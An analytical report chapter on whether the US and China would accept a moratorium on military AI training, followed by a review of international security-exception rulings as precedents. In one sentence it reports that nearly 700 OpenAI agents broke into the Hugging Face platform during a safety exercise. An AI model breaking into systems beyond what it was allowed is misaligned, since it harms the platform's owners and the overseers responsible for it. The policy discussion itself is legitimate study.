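The defence officials who matter most to negotiating a training moratorium are those of the United States and China. For years, both governments' positions on military AI have mostly concerned which weapons should be lawful, who should decide to use force, and how armies should test the systems they field. Neither government has publicly proposed or accepted a limit on how much AI its own armed forces may train. No formal negotiation has yet raised such a limit, and neither government has said it would demand an exemption from one. A few of their texts mention the development of military AI, but in terms so general that a government could follow them and still train a model of any size.

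### American rules and votes

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons that select their own targets remain lawful, but senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before fielding. Whether a system needs this approval depends on what it does, not on the size of its training run. The directive would require approval for a small vision model that lets a missile choose its target, but not for an enormous language model used by headquarters staff.

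In February 2023 the United States proposed a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published a final version that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China has not. Endorsing states make a non-binding promise to keep their military AI within international law, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, test each system for its intended purpose, and be able to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. The February draft also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final version left this out. These promises apply to systems that a military has built or is building for a known purpose. They would do little about the unpredictability of very large models, which worries supporters of a moratorium.

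The table compares the two governments' records since then. The summits it lists are part of a series on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea started.

| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague summit, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| American political declaration, 2023 | Proposed it | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | For | Abstained |
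| Blueprint for action, Seoul summit, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained |
| Declaration, A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

None of these texts is binding or restricts training, so signing one committed a state to little. The American record is still discouraging for anyone who wants a long moratorium. Within three years the United States went from writing the leading declaration on military AI to refusing one that 35 of the 85 states at A Coruña signed, and the main change in that time was a new president. China has been more consistent, accepting general principles and avoiding most texts that go further.

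The two governments have found it easier to agree on AI when military uses are excluded. In 2024 the United States and then China each sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that applies only outside the military domain, and each co-sponsored the other's.

American law came closest to regulating training in October 2023, when President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP. The order did not limit the size of training runs, and only companies had to report, so a military laboratory would not have had to report its own. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

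### The Pentagon as customer

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, published a strategy for an "AI-first" force. He wanted troops and staff to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of imperfect alignment. Scher and colleagues believe the reverse, and the treaty they propose depends on leaders agreeing with them.

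The 30-day target also shows how a moratorium would affect the Pentagon, which relies on companies to train a better model every few months. If they stopped, the Pentagon would get no new models, and its officials would have to decide whether to start a large training programme of their own, which they have never needed. The Pentagon's current practice of buying models is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a ban on training them.

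Hegseth has continued to expand the programme. On 30 September 2026 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to increase the use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). In June Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills on how people work with AI in war, intended to preserve human accountability, judgement and skills as the armed forces adopt it. Congress has not passed either bill.

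The companies that supply the Pentagon have tried to set limits of their own. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Hegseth's strategy then called for contracts that allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which could keep other defence contractors from working with it. OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks instead. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

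Both restrictions in that dispute were about use, but the dispute also bears on who would carry out an exempt training run. Officials reportedly threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The best American engineers and chips for frontier training are at private companies, some of which might not want to train a military model while the rest of the world had stopped. With an exemption in place, a president could try to use the law to compel them to do it.

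### Classified training today

A model can work with secret documents without being trained on them. When Microsoft installed a version of GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies in 2024, on a network cut off from the internet, it kept the model static. Analysts could give the model files to read, but its parameters did not change, so it did not retain the secrets in them. If Microsoft had trained the model on those files, the model might later have revealed a secret to someone not cleared to see it. Most of the classified work that American agencies have made public uses static models. As far as outsiders can tell, so does the work under the agreements the Pentagon signed with eight companies in May 2026.

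In June 2025 Anthropic announced that it had built versions of its Claude models for American national-security customers. It said these models handled classified material better and refused to engage with it less often, but did not say that it had trained them on such material. In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The department would first test how well models performed after training on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. It is not publicly known whether any company has since begun training on classified data under this plan.

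A programme like that would probably fit within Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. Nobody has confirmed a classified American training run at frontier scale. A government could keep one secret, but it would need thousands of the chips that companies are competing to buy. It would also need some of a few hundred specialists, whose colleagues would notice their absence.

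The American government is acquiring hardware that would make such a run easier. In October 2025 the Department of Energy announced a computer with 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips for Argonne National Laboratory, which does unclassified science. Each chip is roughly twice as fast as an H100. The same month Los Alamos, one of the nuclear weapons laboratories, announced a smaller computer called Mission for classified work, due in 2027. Neither announcement described a plan to train a general-purpose frontier model. Under a moratorium, other states would still want to know what both machines were being used for, and an American government would try hardest to keep inspectors out of sites like the one housing Mission.

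### What China has proposed

In 2018, Chinese diplomats told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that China would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, then clarified that they did not mean a ban on developing them. Their definition covered only weapons that, among other things, killed indiscriminately and could not be stopped once started, which hardly any army would want. Elsa Kania, an American researcher on Chinese military technology, described the position at the time as strategic ambiguity, because China could support a ban without losing anything.

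In December 2021 China sent the same forum a position paper on military AI, its fullest statement on the subject. The paper urged countries, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. It also asked them to show self-restraint in AI research and development, which is the closest either government has come to addressing training in its publications on military AI. But the paper leaves each state to judge its own restraint and gives no measure, threshold or means of verification. In a treaty, such a request would be weaker than a prohibition with a self-judging exception, because it prohibits nothing.

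China has maintained this position in later documents. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, it asked major powers to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI. Its arms-control white paper of November 2025 repeats the objection to seeking absolute superiority and the demand for human control. China's 2023 domestic measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to a laboratory that trains a model for internal use, military or otherwise.

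Chinese officials also want a different venue. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 28 September 2026 that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). In October Wang Yi, China's top diplomat, called for talks with the United States on "globally-applicable rules and standards". The report of his call in Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) does not mention armed forces. China wants the UN to write the rules, yet it has abstained on the resolutions on autonomous weapons that the General Assembly has adopted.

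### How China's armed forces get their models

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) also seems to adapt commercial models rather than train its own from scratch. In November 2024, Reuters described a paper by Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's leading research institute, who had built a military assistant called ChatBIT. They started with a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download, and trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue.

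If each record ran to 1,000 tokens, one pass through all of them took about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the draft treaties' limit. A single H100 chip could do that in under six hours. Neither draft would have restricted even ten passes or required safeguards for them. A moratorium would leave the PLA free to do this kind of work indefinitely, and inspectors would have no realistic way to find it.

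Since then the PLA has turned to Chinese models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA procurement notices that year mentioned DeepSeek. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024, and found many private companies and universities among the winners as well as state-owned arms manufacturers. Such notices show what the PLA wanted to buy, not what worked, and they would not include the most secret purchases. A large classified training run could therefore be missing from this record, as it would be from the American one.

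Both armed forces thus depend on commercial frontier AI development, which a moratorium would pause. The mix of suppliers would also make a military exception hard to police in China. If a university trains a large model under a civilian grant and the PLA adapts it a month later, a rival will call the whole training run military, and the university will deny that any of it was.

The PLA's goals for AI are clearer than its current capabilities. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the PLA hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions humans must make.

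### The nuclear statement of November 2024

According to the White House, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. They also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

The sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them. A military can comply with it and still use AI to detect incoming missiles, rank targets or advise the president on how to respond, all of which may shape the decision before a person makes it. The restriction was also easy to accept, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. It was valuable mainly as a first step, since the two leaders had never before jointly accepted any restriction on military AI.

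The other sentence is about development, which might seem to include training. China had used the same adjectives in its own initiative a year earlier, and the United States could adopt them without changing anything it was doing. The leaders did not say what kind of development would be imprudent.

### The agreement of September 2026

Trump has been more openly hostile to restrictions than Biden was. Before Xi's state visit in September 2026, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". After the visit, Trump said that the United States would not slow down. He may have been right that China did not want a slowdown either, since neither side's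 published account of the visit records a request for one, although Xi, unlike Trump, was asking for some change.

The United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but their accounts differ in ways that would matter to anyone drafting a treaty.

The first difference is over what the talks are about. The White House wrote that the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", or SI, in place of artificial intelligence. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, refers only to artificial intelligence. Trump uses the new term for every kind of AI, including office chatbots. Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" much more narrowly, for something that does not exist yet. A promise to limit "SI" could therefore apply to almost all AI or, for now, to no existing system.

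The two governments also describe the start of the dialogue differently. The White House promised a "next exchange" by November, and Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* took this to mean the inaugural talks. China's commerce ministry said that officials had already held the first session during trade consultations from 20 to 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry named the leaders as Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, who also run the trade talks. Economic officials therefore run the only standing dialogue on AI between the two governments, and they are the officials most likely to exempt armed forces by habit.

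China's foreign ministry said the United States and China had agreed to sign a memorandum on communication and crisis prevention between their armed forces, according to *Thượng đỉnh Mỹ*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Quảng Ninh. The report lists the memorandum separately from the AI channel. The ministry's one-page statement gave few details.

The governments had not specified which incidents would trigger the channel or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Yeni Şafak reports that Bessent suggested the talks might cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

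Experts who spoke to VOA suggested which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Nearly 700 OpenAI agents had done something similar in July, breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents during AI research.

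An accident in a classified run would belong to Sisson's second category, and a rival would very much want to know about it. But Triolo's account of how the channel might work starts with domestic laws that require companies to report serious incidents to their own governments, and those laws would not cover armed forces unless legislators included them. Triolo also said that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, which suggests that either side might stop using it rather than reveal a secret programme.

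### What November produced

Bessent raised expectations for the next round in a speech on 10 November. He said that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This testing would take place after training, and it might not cover military models, which may never be released.

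Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Export controls are the only way the United States tries to limit the computation available for Chinese military AI, and it accepts no matching limit on itself.

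Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside a summit of Pacific economies. According to the Chinese account, Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared shortly afterwards. The same day, China, Russia and the United States declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The summary of the declaration in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) does not mention AI in nuclear forces, although that was the one subject on which the American and Chinese leaders had already made a joint statement.

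Bessent announced the most specific result in a television interview the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the two presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and added in the same sentence that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The first rule forbids a drone from identifying and destroying a single lorry without human involvement, while the second probably allows it. Bessent then gave a third version, that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. One general could satisfy this rule by approving a campaign in which machines choose every target.

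According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains the agreement, so for now the evidence for it is an American minister's summary of a private conversation. China has asked for human control of weapons since at least 2021, so it might well confirm the principle, but the two armed forces would argue about the wording.

Trump's remarks that week were mixed. At the summit he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. He told NBC that he and Xi thought some minimal safeguards would be good but had not discussed definitions, as HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports. Back in Washington he announced "joint guardrails", and in the same press conference said that "whoever wins SI wins". Frudd also reports that he was open to "reasonable" rules as long as they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. These remarks could leave room for patient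 diplomacy, but all of Trump's conditions were about American leadership and money, and a training moratorium would threaten both.

It is unclear whether officials also held the dialogue session due by the end of November. The presidents were expected to meet again in December at a summit in Miami.

### Disagreement about where the talks can lead

American and Chinese analysts differ on how much further the two governments can go. VOA reported before the Shenzhen meeting that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to stop. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough either, but thought that even a modest agreement could become a foundation for later ones. Wang Zichen of the Center for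 China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. According to Báo Quảng Ninh, he saw the emphasis on working-level talks, military dialogue and crisis management as an effort to make stability depend less on the two presidents' friendship.

Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that he thinks the United States wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Remarks by Treasury Secretary Bessent support this interpretation. He said that the agreement on human involvement had nothing to do with competition, and that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

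These interpretations conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of agreement. Both sides can follow rules on human involvement and use an incident channel while they keep training. Sisson and Wang may be right that more agreements of this kind will come. McGuire's and Cui's doubts apply to a limit on training, which would slow the race itself. Success with agreements that don't restrict training is weak evidence that the two sides would agree to limit it.

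What each government would want from a military exception also depends on how far ahead the United States is. Bessent believes China is probably "many years behind" in making advanced chips, while McGuire thinks it is close enough in AI to keep trying. If Bessent is right, an exception would favour the Pentagon, and China should prefer no exception or a low ceiling for both countries. If McGuire is right, both armed forces could use an exception, and their governments might grant it to each other without much argument.

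The existing channel offers a modest way to find out what the two governments think. Either could ask the other whether an accident during a classified training run would count as an incident. They could answer without accepting a limit or revealing any particular run, but each would have to say for the first time whether it has any obligation to the other regarding its military AI training.

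## Can anyone overrule a state that invokes its own security?

If the United States and China did accept such an obligation, each would probably keep a right to set it aside for its own security. The other would want someone independent to check that the reason was genuine. International courts and panels have dealt with similar claims in disputes over trade, intelligence files, warships and whaling. They have usually kept some power to review these claims, but governments that lost have often found a way to continue the disputed conduct.

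### Article XXI of the GATT

The best-known security exception is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under paragraph (a), a state need not hand over "any information the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". Under paragraph (b), it may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect those interests, but only in three situations:

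- the action relates to nuclear materials;
- it relates to the arms trade, or to trade in other goods that supplies a military establishment;
- the state takes it "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

A government defending a classified training run would want the equivalent of both paragraphs, (b) to justify the run and (a) to keep its details secret. Paragraph (a) gives governments more latitude because it has no list of circumstances, so it applies in peacetime too. The United States relied on it as early as 1949, when Czechoslovakia asked how it was licensing exports to Eastern Europe.

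The words "which it considers" leave something to the state, but lawyers disagree about how much. On the narrowest reading, the state decides only whether its action is necessary. On a wider reading, it also decides what its essential security interests are. On the widest, it also decides whether there is an emergency, so it can use the exception whenever it likes.

### How the Traffic in Transit panel divided the decision

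A WTO panel first chose between these readings in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia had stopped lorries and trains bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan from entering directly from Ukraine. They had to go through Belarus instead, and some goods could not cross Russia without special permission. When Ukraine complained, Russia replied that it had invoked Article XXI and the panel could not review its decision. The United States, a third party to the case, called the matter "non-justiciable" because it saw no legal standard by which a judge could decide it.

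The panel rejected both arguments and answered five questions, some for itself and some largely by deferring to Russia.

1. Was there a war or other emergency? The panel decided this for itself. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic quarrels do not qualify. United Nations resolutions and foreign sanctions persuaded the panel that an emergency had existed since 2014.
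2. Did Russia act during the emergency? The panel compared the dates and found that it had.
3. Which essential security interests were at stake? Russia could mostly define these itself, but in good faith, so it could not relabel a commercial interest as a security one. It had to describe them well enough to show that they were real, and a state has to give more detail the further its emergency is from armed conflict.
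4. Could the measures protect those interests? The panel asked only whether they were so remote from the emergency that this was implausible.
5. Were the measures necessary? The panel left this to Russia and did not ask whether something milder would have worked.

Russia won while disclosing very little. It described the emergency as a hypothetical question about unrest in a neighbouring country, and cited paragraph (a) when it declined to say more. The panel found this "minimally satisfactory" because the conflict with Ukraine was public knowledge. Ukraine had argued that a state cannot use its right to secrecy under (a) to avoid proving its defence under (b), but the panel did not have to settle the point. A panel would find the point much harder to avoid in a dispute about a classified training run, because there might be no public facts to make up for what the state withheld.

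The panel found support for its reading in the negotiations of 1947, when the United States proposed the wording for the charter of a planned trade organisation. The GATT took its security article from that charter. The War Department's representative on the American delegation wanted each state to interpret the exception for itself. Other members of the delegation feared that governments would abuse this, and one said it would be "far better to abandon all work on the Charter". The delegation rejected the idea in a vote. Seventy years later, the American government was arguing for much the same freedom.

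Good faith is a weak test when a government has several motives. *Separating the Political from the Economic*, an economic analysis of the case, finds obvious commercial reasons for Russia's restrictions and questions whether they were plausible as security measures. Ukraine had similarly called the 2016 measures retaliation for its trade agreement with the European Union. The panel replied that the agreement was connected to the breakdown in relations between the two countries. A state seeking an exemption for a model it wanted for both defence and industry could probably pass the same test.

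### Panels that rejected the defence

Saudi Arabia was the first state to lose on this point, at least in part. After cutting all diplomatic and economic ties with Qatar in June 2017, it effectively prevented the Qatari broadcaster beIN from hiring Saudi lawyers and did not prosecute beoutQ, an operation pirating beIN's channels. Saudi Arabia invoked an exception in the WTO's intellectual-property agreement whose wording matches Article XXI, and in 2020 a panel applied the Traffic in Transit test to that exception.

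The National's *WTO rules on TV piracy dispute between Saudi Arabia and Qatar* reports that the panel accepted the national-security defence for the obstacles to beIN's civil claims, because they fitted a policy of ending contact with Qataris. But the panel rejected the defence for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute, because it could see no plausible link between tolerating the piracy and Saudi security. Saudi Arabia could have prosecuted a pirate without dealing with any Qatari, and the piracy also hurt broadcasters and sports bodies from other countries. According to Sanklecha's *A Look at the WTO Panel Report* (2020), no panel in the trading system's 73 years had rejected a national-security defence before.

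The United States lost more heavily in December 2022. It had put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium in 2018, arguing that a worldwide glut threatened industries its security depended on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey complained separately. The panels held that an emergency had to be at least comparable to war in its effect on international relations, and that the glut did not meet that standard. Later that month, another panel ruled against an American requirement that goods from Hong Kong carry the label "China", introduced in response to China's crackdown on the territory's freedoms. The panel accepted that relations had suffered, but found that the damage was not serious enough to count as an emergency.

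The American government rejected these rulings, as it had said it would reject any review. The *Third Party Submission of the United States of America* (2019), filed in the Saudi case by USTR, the office that negotiates American trade deals, argued that the exception is self-judging, meaning that a panel can only record that a state has invoked it. *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a commentary on a trade-law blog, had already doubted that Washington would obey a ruling against its steel tariffs, but added that this might not matter much because other countries were already retaliating.

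### An appeal court with no members

A losing state can suspend a panel's ruling indefinitely by appealing, without having to defy it. A panel report becomes binding only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it during an appeal. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals, has had too few members to do so since December 2019 and none since November 2020, because the United States blocks new appointments. Saudi Arabia appealed in July 2020, when nobody was available to hear the case, according to antidumping.vn's *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures* (2020). Saudi Arabia and Qatar dropped the dispute in 2022 after restoring relations. The United States appealed against the steel and labelling reports in January 2023. Members adopted the Traffic in Transit report within weeks because neither side appealed.

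Little had changed by late 2026. In February the United States appealed a ruling on its clean-energy tax credits, and China complained that the Appellate Body was not functioning, according to EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles* (2026). In September the United States blocked the selection of new Appellate Body members for the 100th time, according to Law360's *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*. The WTO's General Council met the next month but made no decisions on reform, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports.

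*US Blocks WTO Review Of Sweeping Tariffs On Brazil* (McLoone, 2026) reports that on 24 November the United States also blocked Brazil's first request for a panel on American tariffs. This only delays the case, because a state cannot block a second request.

Some members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead, as EIN Presswire's *Panel to review Indian measures on solar, IT goods* describes, but this works only between governments that join, and the United States has not. The dispute over security is also part of the wider breakdown. Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* explains that Washington made the review of Article XXI(b) a sticking point in talks on repairing the system. A moratorium could avoid the procedural trap if the great powers first agreed that rulings stay in force during an appeal and that no single party can block the appointment of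 judges.

### Two rulings from the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, has ruled on security clauses both with and without the words "it considers". In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States, which had mined its harbours and was supporting rebels against its government. The United States imposed a trade embargo the following year. A 1956 treaty between the two countries allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. In 1986 the Court noted that this clause, unlike Article XXI of the GATT, lacked the words "it considers". The judges could therefore assess necessity themselves, and they found that neither the mining nor the embargo had been necessary.

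The United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case against it at the International Court of Justice in 1985, after losing on jurisdiction. It later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the court's 1986 judgment, and Nicaragua withdrew its claim in 1991. The judges had strong powers of review but could not make a permanent member of the Security Council obey.

The treaty in Djibouti v. France (2008) let either country refuse to help with a criminal case if "it considers" that helping is likely to harm its security or other essential interests. Djibouti asked France for its file on the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge whose body was found near Djibouti's capital in 1995. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained intelligence documents.

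The ICJ held that even this discretion had to be exercised in good faith. It accepted that the French judge's reasons fell within the clause, and did not order France to hand over the file. But it found that France had violated a separate article of the treaty by not giving Djibouti reasons for the refusal, and considered that finding a sufficient remedy.

Djibouti's case is the closer precedent for a classified training run because it concerned secrets. It suggests that a court can require a state to explain its decision even when the treaty leaves that decision to the state. But the explanation can be short, and a state that gives none may face only a public finding against it. A moratorium could impose a heavier penalty, such as suspending the state's right to conduct exempt runs until it gives its reasons.

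Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general jurisdiction. France agreed to let the Court hear Djibouti's case only after Djibouti had filed it. A moratorium that relied on the Court would need its own clause giving the Court jurisdiction.

### Military activities at sea

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state may declare in advance that it will not accept binding settlement of disputes "concerning military activities". Its navy must still follow the convention, but a tribunal cannot rule on whether it has done so. The opt-out does not include the words "it considers", which would let the state judge what is military, so tribunals decide that.

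In 2016, a tribunal hearing a case that the Philippines had brought against China refused to rule on a standoff at Second Thomas Shoal, where Chinese ships had confronted marines on a grounded Philippine vessel, because the situation was plainly military. But it did rule on China's construction of artificial islands, because China had repeatedly described the work as civilian and the tribunal would not call it military when China itself had not. China refused to take part in the case and ignored the ruling.

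The line between military activity and law enforcement is not always so clear. In November 2018 Russia seized three Ukrainian naval vessels and their crews near the Kerch Strait. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea considered what had happened rather than the type of ship. In a provisional ruling, it found that the arrest looked more like law enforcement than military activity, and ordered Russia to release the ships and all 24 sailors. In 2022 an arbitral tribunal disagreed in part, treating the confrontation before the arrest as military, and therefore outside its jurisdiction, but the detention that followed as non-military.

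A government that called a data centre civilian to avoid suspicion might find it hard to call the same building military when inspectors accused it of an illegal training run. A case where a company trains one model for both a bank and an air force would be more difficult. The opt-out for military activities also suits a moratorium meant to bind armed forces poorly, because a military training run would remain illegal but no tribunal could rule that it was.

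### Whaling in the Antarctic

The whaling case is the closest of these precedents, because it concerned a moratorium with permits that each government could issue to its own people. The whaling convention of 1946 set up the International Whaling Commission, which adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982. But Article VIII lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limits on numbers and other conditions it "thinks fit". The government must send proposed permits to the commission's scientific committee, which can comment on them but not refuse them. A defence ministry would welcome a similar clause for training runs, because its own government could then exempt them.

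Japan issued such permits for 27 seasons in a row. Its first Antarctic programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 seasons from 1987. The second, JARPA II, began in 2005 and aimed to kill about 850 minke, 50 fin and 50 humpback whales a year. Australia sued in May 2010, arguing that JARPA II was commercial whaling presented as research. The convention allows the sale of meat from whales killed for research, so selling it did not by itself prove Australia's case.

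Japan at first argued that the ICJ could intervene only if a whaling permit was arbitrary or issued in bad faith, but during the hearings it accepted that its decision had to be objectively reasonable. The Court asked whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether the whales were killed "for purposes of" that research. To answer the second question, it examined whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. Japan had discretion over the numbers and conditions in its permits, but not over whether their purpose was scientific.

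Under this standard, the judges did not have to work out what Japanese officials really wanted. The court accepted that JARPA II could broadly be called scientific research, so the outcome depended on whether its scale made sense.

- The minke target was about double that of the first programme, although the two programmes had much the same aims. Japan could not adequately explain the increase.
- Japan calculated the minke target for a six-year research period and the other two for 12 years. A shorter period requires more whales each year, and the judges found no convincing reason for the difference. The targets for fin and humpback whales were too small to measure everything the programme was supposed to measure.
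- The catch was far below the targets. Japan took 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, and in the first seven seasons it took 18 fin whales and no humpbacks. It blamed protesters and a fire on its factory ship, yet did not revise its aims or targets. If the research could still succeed with so few whales, it had never needed 850.
- Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II, but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine whales.

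In March 2014 the Court ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits did not qualify for the exception. Japan had therefore broken the moratorium. The Court ordered Japan to revoke the permits and issue no more under JARPA II.

Japan cancelled its next Antarctic catch. In October 2015 it stopped accepting the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about living marine resources, and that winter it sent its ships back under a new research programme. The new target was 333 minke whales a year, much lower than the old one but higher than the 251 Japan had caught in the last season of JARPA II. Japan met this target in four successive seasons. It then left the convention on 30 June 2019, resumed commercial whaling in its own waters the next day, and has not hunted in the Antarctic since.

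The whaling judgment had some effect, since Japan obeyed the Court's order and set lower catch targets afterwards. But the Court had condemned only one programme and left the exception for scientific whaling in place, so Japan could design another. Japan later left the whaling convention. A training moratorium could require a state that lost such a case to get outside approval for its next permit.

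A court would find it harder to review a training run in this way. The whale catches were public, and statisticians can calculate roughly how many animals a study needs. Nobody has a similar formula for how many FLOP a navy needs to detect break-ins on its ships. The results might also be secret, so judges would have no published papers to count. They could still spot some inconsistencies, for example if a ministry asked for 20 times its last allowance for the same stated purpose. Inconsistencies would be easier to spot if the treaty made each state record, before the run began, its aims and how it calculated the compute required.

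### The Traffic in Transit test applied to a training run

Consider again Country A's navy and its model for detecting AI-directed break-ins. Suppose the moratorium has a self-judging clause with no list of circumstances, and Country B complains to a panel that follows Traffic in Transit.

The panel would skip the first two questions, since A would not need an emergency. A would have to name the interest it was protecting, presumably the security of its fleet, and show that the run could plausibly serve it. Training on records of past break-ins would easily meet that standard. The panel would let A decide whether the navy needed 50 times the ordinary limit, because that is a question of necessity. B would probably win only if A had done something hard to connect with defence, such as training a shopping assistant for a retailer.

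If the clause applied only "in time of war or other emergency in international relations", B could argue that there was no emergency, and A could not settle the question by asserting that there was one. Ordinary rivalry over AI would probably not qualify, judging by the steel and Hong Kong rulings, but a naval blockade probably would. This version would stop most exempt runs in quiet times but permit them in a crisis, when a new military model would alarm rivals most.

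A's navy might object that it cannot wait for a crisis to begin, because a run on its 8,000 chips takes about six months. If a crisis began and then ended halfway through the run, A could argue that it had started the run during the emergency, which was all the Traffic in Transit panel required for measures that were still in force. B would reply that the exception should end with the emergency. A drafter could settle this by adding a sentence on whether a run started during an emergency may continue after it ends.

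The choice of circumstances therefore matters as much as having a list. If drafters copied the GATT's wording on supplying a military establishment, almost any training run for defence would qualify at any time. They could instead exempt training only after inspectors found that another party had exceeded the limit. That would address the fear that a rival will cheat, and a panel could verify that the inspectors had made the finding. It would not satisfy a government that expected the cheating to go undetected.

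A right to withhold information could undo any of these versions by leaving the panel with almost nothing to test. The treaty could let a state keep its secrets but bar it from relying on the exception unless it discloses enough to show that the exception applies. Ukraine asked for a similar rule but did not get a ruling on it.

Drafters who wanted stricter review could follow the whaling convention's wording and permit training runs "for purposes of defence", leaving out the phrase "it considers". Judges could then ask whether the size of a run was reasonable for its stated aim. Military leaders would be less likely to accept this wording for that reason.

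### Years of litigation and months of training

Even a favourable ruling may come too late. For each dispute, the table shows the number of full months from the formal start to the ruling, and how many 183-day training runs like the navy's A could have completed back to back in that time.

| Dispute | Started | Ruling | Full months | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi intellectual property | October 2018 | June 2020 | 20 | 3 |
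| Hong Kong labels | October 2020 | December 2022 | 25 | 4 |
| Nicaragua v. United States | April 1984 | June 1986 | 26 | 4 |
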